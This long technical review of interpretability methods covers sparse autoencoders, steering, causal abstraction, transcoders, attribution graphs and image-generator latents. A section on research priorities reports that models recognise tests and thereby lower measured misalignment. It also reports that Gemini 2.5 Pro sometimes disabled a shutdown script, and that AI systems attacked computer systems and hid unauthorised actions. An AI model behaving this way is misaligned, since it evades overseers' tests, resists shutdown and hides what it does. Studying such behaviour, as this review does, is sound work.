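Most of the effects were small. With Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, removing a latent lowered its token's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 reduces the odds of a token by about 23%, which means few of these latents are necessary in the strict sense used in the table above. Removing early latents changed the readings at later layers about seven times as much as removing late ones did, so an early feature can have effects that its own token's final score does not measure.

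### Edits outside the normal range

Later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces. An edit that moves an activation far outside that range can change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature's usual role. Incoherent output is one sign of this.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with latents that activate on introspective questions, adding up to 1,000 units to activations with an average length of about 1,577. When they steered with a latent labeled "metaphysical questions" at +1,000, 89% of the answers were repeated words or nonsense. Philosophical words almost disappeared from the answers, but with so many answers broken, this is not evidence that the feature's effect reversed.

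Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that a label may describe what a feature's direction does only within the feature's normal range of strengths. Their main example on Qwen is a latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which activates on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They varied its strength while asking the model questions about itself.

| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
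|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding more of the latent made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the latent simply caused them. At +500, the model instead wrote contemplatively about pondering the nature of thought. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at this strength had normal variety and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for loops and very short answers had flagged none of the 96 answers at +500.

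The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where subtracting 200 units of a similar latent reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written mainly as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text remained as varied as before. This is good evidence that one direction can produce different kinds of coherent text at different strengths, but such cases may be rare, since a search through 50 latents in Qwen found no further example. SAE strengths are also never negative, so a label based on activating texts does not describe what happens far below zero.

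The same issue affects an experiment on three Qwen latents, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder. Subtracting 500 units of any one latent left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Subtracting all three made the model write meaningless codes in parts of 7 of 72 answers, such as "Vc. 100+" in a tomato soup recipe. Subtracting random directions of about the same size did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, and subtracting five other sets of three latents never did.

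The size of the edit therefore does not explain the codes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three latents are jointly necessary for meaningful content. But the edit subtracted a fixed amount at every token, whether or not the latents were active. In a soup recipe, it probably pushed them far below zero instead of removing something the model was using. Setting all three to zero would test necessity more directly.

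AxBench compared steering methods on 500 concepts, and prompting worked better than SAE latents. This result counts against the usefulness of latents for steering, but a latent may still have a specific causal effect even if it is a worse tool than a prompt, which can draw on everything the model has learned about a topic.

### The subspace illusion

A swap can produce exactly the predicted answer even if the model does not normally use the direction. To swap the value along a direction v of length one from prompt A into prompt B, researchers compute

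h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Suppose an activation has two numbers and later layers use only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first number distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value on both prompts. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) combines the two.

| Activation used on prompt B | Value | Output |
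|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Everything copied from A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only v copied from A | (0, 1) | 1 |

The swap along v changes the output because it carries the difference in the first number over into the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The edit creates a variable that the model was not using.

The hidden units of an MLP are especially prone to this. They outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so many directions among them have no effect on the MLP's output, yet activations along some of these directions may still differ between prompts. Makelov and colleagues looked for a feature that tracks the order of names in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations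 along it produces the desired answer. DAS found an apparently successful direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task.

The same method also found a direction that passed further checks of how the model used it, so Makelov and colleagues did not reject such swaps altogether. They considered the residual stream less prone to the illusion. They also showed that editing a model's weights can insert a fact through a dormant pathway, which may explain why such edits work even in layers that don't store the fact.

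Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* Another description of the example uses a second direction, u = (0.71, −0.71), at right angles to v. Swapping v alone raises the output by 1, swapping u alone lowers it by 1, and swapping both leaves it unchanged. In this description, the network uses both directions, but their effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they think real cancellation is implausible as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of directions that cancel.

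### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz proved a general version of this arithmetic. If the changes are small enough for the network to respond roughly linearly, the effects of swapping parts that are at right angles to each other add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

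An experiment tested this on film reviews with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Swapping the whole last activation before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Swapping only a direction learned by DAS had three times that effect, so the rest of the activation must have contributed about −2 times the effect of the full swap. At many earlier points in the networks studied, DAS also had a larger effect than a full swap, sometimes where the full swap had no significant effect.

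The usual DAS objective rewards the largest possible effect. Changing it to target the effect of the full swap removed most of the excess at the final activation across fourteen models. Much of the learned directions' apparent strength therefore came from the training objective.

Comparing a learned direction with a swap of the whole activation is an easy safeguard, because the full swap requires no training. A larger effect from the direction is not evidence that it isolates the concept better. An equal effect does not prove that it isolates the concept either, because training may find a wrong direction that still produces the target effect.

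### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also test a claim about the entire algorithm a network uses. Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler program by changing a variable in the program and its counterpart in the network. If the two outputs always match after these changes, the program is an accurate simplified account of the network.

For example, suppose a network reads two pairs of letters and answers "yes" if the letters match in both pairs or in neither. A candidate program computes P (whether the first two letters match) and Q (whether the last two match), then answers "yes" if P and Q are both true or both false.

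| Input | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B | True | True | Yes |
| A C D E | False | False | Yes |
| A A B B with P from A C D E | False | True | No |

If some direction in the network represents P, copying its value from the second input to the first should change the network's answer to "no". This is a strong test because both inputs have the answer "yes", so copying a direction that only stores the answer would leave the output at "yes". The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such edits for which the network and the program agree.

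The result of a causal test depends on how researchers match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only linear mappings, which might match a variable to a direction or a plane. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proved that, without such restrictions and under mild conditions, researchers can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. One condition is that different inputs have different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved is almost surely true of standard transformers.

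A sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from the activation, calculate P, and convert the edited result into an activation that produces the required answer. The mapping then does the computation that researchers attribute to the network. In experiments, flexible mappings achieved nearly perfect accuracy even on networks with random weights. They also worked on new inputs, so testing on held-out examples would not have exposed the problem.

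The paper recommends linear mappings when researchers have good reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Repeating the search on a network with random weights is a useful control, because a high score there shows that the mapping is too flexible. A search restricted to linear mappings can still produce false positives, since the inflated DAS directions were linear too.

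### Latents that match a feature but stay inactive

Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if an SAE latent points in nearly the same direction, but that latent may not activate when the feature is present. Bal tested this in a toy network with eight dimensions and 22 well-represented features by matching each feature to the most similar latent and presenting the feature to the network on its own.

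In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never activated for their feature, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE. The paper's claim that up to 77% of recovered features are causally inert comes from the poor SAE. That claim is too strong, because the paper identifies only one of those 17 as meeting its own standard for recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of randomness, 18 features met the standard, and 3 of them had inactive latents.

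The failures in the well-trained SAE occurred because the toy network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the usual measure ignores sign. A latent with the direction (1, 0) therefore counts as a perfect match for both features, but the encoder gives it a strength of 1 only for the first. For the second, the encoder computes −1 and sets the result to zero.

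Ablating the latent then has no effect on the second feature, because the latent is already off. Setting the latent to a negative value does steer that feature, with high specificity. A latent that works for steering may therefore be useless for monitoring. Checking the sign of the match, or whether the latent activates, would catch these cases.

Evidence from a real language model is limited. Bal compared 83 concepts with an SAE for GPT-2 small, using a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts met the threshold, and one of their latents never activated when its concept was present.

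Even a latent that activates reliably may have no effect on the output. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial grammars. One SAE latent activated only on adjectives, but fixing it at values across its whole range barely changed the mix of parts of speech. Another activated when an arithmetic expression needed exactly one more part, but setting it to its highest value when more parts were needed did not make the model stop after one.

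### Reasoning features and surface cues

Some SAE latents activate much more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text, and several studies have described them as reasoning features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these latents respond to reasoning or to the words that usually accompany it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents with the largest difference in activation between the two kinds of text and inserted a few of each latent's most activating words or phrases into ordinary web text.

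In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to the inserted words, though some only weakly. For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model wrote text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning so that the latent barely activated. None of the 248 met the researchers' standard for a reasoning feature. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down".

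The standard is strict, and a long enough search for counterexamples might disprove many other labels too. The results also cover only individual latents, so reasoning could still be spread over many of them. Ma and colleagues suggest why an SAE might capture surface cues more readily than reasoning. A word such as "wait" can be represented along one direction, while the reasoning around it varies in many small ways. The sparsity penalty removes many small contributions more readily than one large one.

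These tests mostly examine what activates a latent. To test effects on the output, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the latents, each at twice its maximum strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the latent. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the two scores below that suggest that steering disrupted the model's answers in general. Steering with a random direction of the same size would help separate general disruption from a specific effect on reasoning.

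### Manipulating groups of features

The strongest positive evidence for SAE latents comes from groups of latents that produce specific new answers. The China example comes from an experiment in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They started with the five strongest latents at each token and layer of Gemma 2 2B, and linked latents in neighbouring layers if their strengths across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After they removed latents active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, the remaining links formed separate groups.

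Some groups corresponded to concepts, such as China, and others to relations, such as "capital city". To change a concept, the team set its group to zero and amplified the group for another concept. When they replaced China with Nigeria in a question about China's language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%. When they replaced both the concept and the relation in a question about China's currency, the model gave "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria, a probability of 70%.

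| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The figures are the share of edits that produced the answer predicted for the new combination. A nonspecific disturbance would be very unlikely to turn questions about one country into correct answers about another 96% of the time. Editing groups of latents also worked better than editing single latents. On the country questions, editing only the most influential latent for each concept and relation succeeded in 83%, 83% and 75% of cases.

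When the researchers tried to make the model produce the past tense of "sink", it sometimes answered "sought" or "slid", so the group they had labelled "sink" may represent words that start with "s". Edits meant to make the model give a synonym or antonym instead of what the question asked for failed almost completely, perhaps because many answers are acceptable, so no single set of latents can promote the right one. When the question already asked for a synonym or antonym, edits that replaced only the verb succeeded in 61% of cases for synonyms and 45% for antonyms.

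Specificity varied in the same way. Ablating the groups for country facts left accuracy on verbs at 100% and reduced accuracy on translation only to 93%. Ablating the groups for verbs reduced accuracy on country facts to 73% and on translation to 64%, which suggests that the verb groups also contribute to more general processing.

Deng and colleagues selected and combined groups by hand, partly by checking which ones changed the model's answers in the expected way, so the success rates may be higher than automatic selection would achieve. However, the steering tests used questions worded differently from the prompts that identified the groups, so the effects do not depend on one phrasing.

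## Tracing a path of features from prompt to answer

Swapping a model's "China" features for its "Nigeria" features can change an answer in the predicted way, but it does not show the steps between the features and the answer. To find those steps, researchers have to follow each feature's effect through the attention and MLP layers in between. MLPs are the main obstacle, because a feature's effect passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

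### Transcoders

Suppose one SAE finds a "Dallas" feature in an MLP's input, and another finds a "Texas" feature in its output. Researchers can measure how much "Texas" responds to "Dallas" on one prompt, but the response may differ on another prompt that activates different neurons.

A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP with a sparse approximation. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing an activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs with the original SAE loss, except that the squared error became

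‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖²

where x is the MLP's input and TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction.

Each feature has an encoder direction e, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction d, which it writes back. At a single token, the direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The strength zᵢ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it describes the connection on every prompt. Replacing dᵢ with a token's embedding gives that token's direct effect on the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish surnames.

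Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each from the same layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE latents.

### From transcoders to a replacement model

When each layer has its own transcoder, a single concept can produce a long chain of near-identical features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a path with seven steps between Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The paper's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this chain to features in layer 1.

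A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of the MLP at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a₁ + W_2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here a₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and W_1→ℓ holds the directions those features write at layer ℓ. The largest CLT for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

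Substituting these reconstructions for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt the researchers construct a local replacement model that adds back the part of each MLP output that the reconstruction missed. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each position draws on the others) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.

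The local replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt it was built for, but only because the researchers added the transcoder's errors back. Even a poor transcoder would produce an exact match this way, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

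A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the source's strength and w_s→t adds up all the linear routes between them, including routes through frozen attention. For example, a "Texas" feature might receive these inputs:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| "state" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error | – | – | 0.8 |

The edges sum to 6, the feature's value before its threshold is applied. The error has no inputs, so we can't trace the 0.8 it contributes back any further.

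Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. A path's influence is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence on the answer is the sum over all paths between them. If "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", which supplies 60% of the input to the answer, that path contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

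The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt where the model forms an acronym from "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. They can share a supernode because only the initial D matters for this task.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

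Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state and then recall the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the score of "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut edge directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

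To test this account, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting them to negative multiples of their usual strengths. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

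They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. Suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features on the original prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

The changes in the answer are better evidence than the changes in other features. The method holds the edited values fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer automatically match the graph. The answer "Sacramento" is especially strong evidence because the graph predicts it specifically. However, suppressing "Texas" below zero does more than remove it, so the experiment cannot show how much of the usual answer depends on "Texas" and how much on the shortcut.

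### Adding 36 and 59

Addition makes features easier to check, because researchers can run every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and see which pairs activate each feature. When Ameisen and colleagues traced "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found parallel paths. One combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, for example as roughly 92, and together the paths give 95.

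The model needs an intermediate step because a single feature cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before its threshold, a feature that reads them separately has the value

f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + b

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model avoids this problem by using features for specific combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which later features combine into sums.

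Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That would fit if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from the same reasoning, so the researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached its answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model may have learned to explain addition from text written by people, but to calculate by whatever method predicted the right answer. The graph is incomplete, so it does not completely rule out carrying, but the suppression experiments support the parallel paths.

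### How faithful the graphs are

Running the replacement model is the hardest test of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because nothing corrects the CLT's errors. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest CLT had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The normalised reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

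Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from sources other than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the answer's input that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error. If each of four steps gets 90% of its input from features, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

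| Transcoder and model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One transcoder per layer, 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| CLT, 18-layer model, same prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Improved CLT, Qwen3-8B, average of 100 prompts | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The last row comes from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The method activates 360 features per token and learns how to divide them between layers. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, receive 12 to 14 features each, and the last layer receives about one. The CLT still left 27% of the variance unexplained. A higher replacement score does not always mean better reconstruction. In the same study, a CLT with 452 active features scored higher than two of the alternatives despite a larger reconstruction error.

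These scores do not measure whether the original model uses the same steps. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same edits in the local replacement model and the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

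Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. One failure involved a malware request disguised with misspellings and random capitals. Almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature being off can affect the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a familiar name suppresses "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require knowing why those features were off.

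### What frozen attention hides

A graph built with frozen attention shows what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it does not show that attention selected the earlier name because it came after "Aunt".

The omission matters more in multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

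An attention score is computed from a query and a key. If both are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, so 100 features on each side give 10,000 terms. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through these interactions and adds them to attribution graphs.

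*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it uses fewer attention connections. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attention effects in a graph. The resulting explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

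### Later tests and uses

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a public library that let other groups build on the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that the library could soon trace Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and that the research group EleutherAI released its own library.

Later research raised doubts about whether the connections in a CLT match those in the model. Suppose a model uses "Copenhagen" to activate "Denmark", and "Denmark" to promote "krone". In a CLT, the "Copenhagen" feature can write "krone" directly at the later layer. This reproduces the output with one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it, but the graph lacks a step that the model uses. The shorter path may also raise the replacement score, because there are fewer steps where errors can enter.

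Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary evidence of this problem in two open CLTs. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model. They also compared how small changes in the input affected an MLP and a per-layer transcoder. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, and nearly all of the agreement came from features that copied neurons. The remaining features alone had a similarity of about 0.05. This test covers only small changes, but it suggests that a transcoder can predict an MLP's output well without responding to input changes as the MLP does.

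The result for arithmetic was more positive. In an open transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of features that matched known addition neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Other studies have changed what the graphs explain or how researchers use them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a probe's score instead of a next token, which shows the features that make a concept detectable. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to predict from a graph's structure whether a reasoning step is correct. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates much of the grouping and labelling of features.

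### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming to fully explain how networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) said that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that partial understanding had produced useful results. It also cited rapid progress in AI, which had created new safety problems to work on.

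They changed partly because of their experience with SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but could not tell how much a smaller error helped them understand a model. They learned more from tasks with a measurable result, such as the probing experiments described earlier. They now recommend choosing a task that indicates progress on a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first.

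Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model was better at recognising tests. Subtracting a steering vector for this recognition raised the rate to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple steering vector.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team did not need to examine its activations.

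The team still recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for researchers who already have a trained CLT, and accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with time. Nanda has been more pessimistic elsewhere. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed CLTs, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

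One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could detect some of what the written reasoning leaves out.

The other main reason is a growing need to investigate what led AI systems to attack real computer systems and to try to conceal actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Such tools support monitors that Anthropic already uses, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

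### The case for complete explanations

Critics of the pragmatic approach argue that short-term tests can discourage fundamental research. One commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical effects of their theories. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think the field already does too much of this relative to its value.

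*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the post, adds that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so the research that survives is whatever scores well on a task, even if it explains little. The reply gives the example of natural language autoencoders, which produce explanations that may be false and that readers cannot trace to a particular part of the activation.

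Cammarata thinks complete explanations are possible because researchers can study a network's neurons directly. He also expects AI agents to run many of the experiments, which would reduce the labour that makes large graphs impractical.

Graphs that include every neuron avoid reconstruction errors but are too large to read. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons, the graphs had lower replacement scores at practical sizes than graphs built from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than graphs built from another common type of transcoder.

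## Latent codes and features in image generators

Most text-to-image systems use two networks. The first starts from random noise and a prompt and produces a latent code, a compact array of numbers. The second, called the decoder, turns the code into pixels. The code is easy to confuse with the first network's activations. A direction in the code can show how the decoder draws a smile, but finding out how the first network came to include one requires examining that network's activations.

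Researchers can use probes, dictionaries and edits at both levels. But the first network usually runs several times for each picture, so they also have to choose when to read or edit its activations.

### Variational autoencoders

The decoder usually comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary autoencoder gives each picture a single code. For each number in the code, a VAE's encoder instead outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training samples the number from that range:

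z = μ + σε

Here ε is random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder turns the sampled code into a reconstruction x̂ of the picture x, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + β·KL

The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from the standard one. For each number in the code, it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, this term is zero, but the code contains no information about the picture. A code with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 is much more informative, and its term is about 6.3. The term therefore penalizes information in the code, as the information bottleneck does.

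Image generators use a small β. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains that without any penalty, codes could have any scale or distribution, which would not suit the fixed amounts of noise that the next stage adds. Squared error alone tends to produce blurry pictures, so the reconstruction loss usually includes a measure of visual similarity and a score from a network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real pictures.

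A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. The VAE of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, shrinks each side eightfold and keeps four numbers at each position, according to *SlotDiT* (2026). The code therefore has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the picture. Storage shrinks by less, because a pixel value takes one byte and a number in the code usually takes at least two.

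### Latent diffusion step by step

Latent diffusion generates codes instead of pixels. During training, the frozen encoder turns a picture into a code x₀. The training program draws noise ε of the same size and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The network receives z_t, t and the picture's caption, and learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀, which is the rate at which the code changes as t increases. This training method is called flow matching. Many older models predict the noise ε instead.

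To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise at t = 1. It predicts the velocity, moves a short distance s the other way, and repeats until t = 0:

z_(t−s) = z_t − s·v

The decoder then turns the final code into pixels. Suppose one number in the code has x₀ = 2 and ε = −1. At t = 0.5, its noisy value is 0.5 and its velocity is −3. A step of 0.25 gives 0.5 − 0.25 × (−3) = 1.25, which is the correct mixture for t = 0.25.

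With the exact velocity, a single step would reach x₀. But many combinations of picture and noise produce the same z_t, so the network can only learn to predict their average velocity, and most models take several steps. Some take 50, while others have extra training that lets them take one to four.

### What the code loses

The 48-fold reduction does the most damage to lettering, fine textures and small objects. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several autoencoders by rFID, which measures how much the statistics of reconstructed pictures differ from those of the originals, so lower scores are better. The VAE of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, scored 0.93 on ordinary photographs and 2.06 on pictures of text. The VAE of the newer FLUX models scored 0.29 and 0.64.

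The main object in a picture is also hard to identify from its VAE code. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to name the main object in a photograph. Probes on Stable Diffusion's VAE code were right 8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for probes on the activations of DINOv2, a network that learns general visual features from unlabelled pictures.

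They therefore replaced the VAE's encoder with a frozen network such as DINOv2 and trained only a decoder, calling the result a representation autoencoder. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the DINOv2 code has 256 positions with 768 numbers each. That makes 196,608 numbers, as many as the picture itself, so the code is not a bottleneck. It still loses detail because DINOv2's training did not require the network to keep everything needed to redraw a picture.

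Feng, Xu and colleagues measured this loss pixel by pixel in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026). With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the signal-to-noise ratio was 17.3 decibels, or a typical error of about 35 on a scale from 0 to 255. Fine-tuning the encoder to reconstruct pictures reduced the typical error to about 9. Yet Zheng and colleagues' frozen DINOv2 encoder scored better on rFID than Stable Diffusion's VAE (0.49 against 0.62). rFID compares whole sets of pictures, not pixels, so a realistic picture with the wrong details can do well on it.

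The richer codes make generators easier to train. Tong and colleagues trained the same generator on two kinds of code and tested whether its pictures showed the requested objects in the right colours and numbers. The generator learned to do this about four times as fast with codes from a representation autoencoder as with codes from the FLUX VAE, though the representation autoencoder reconstructed lettering much less accurately.

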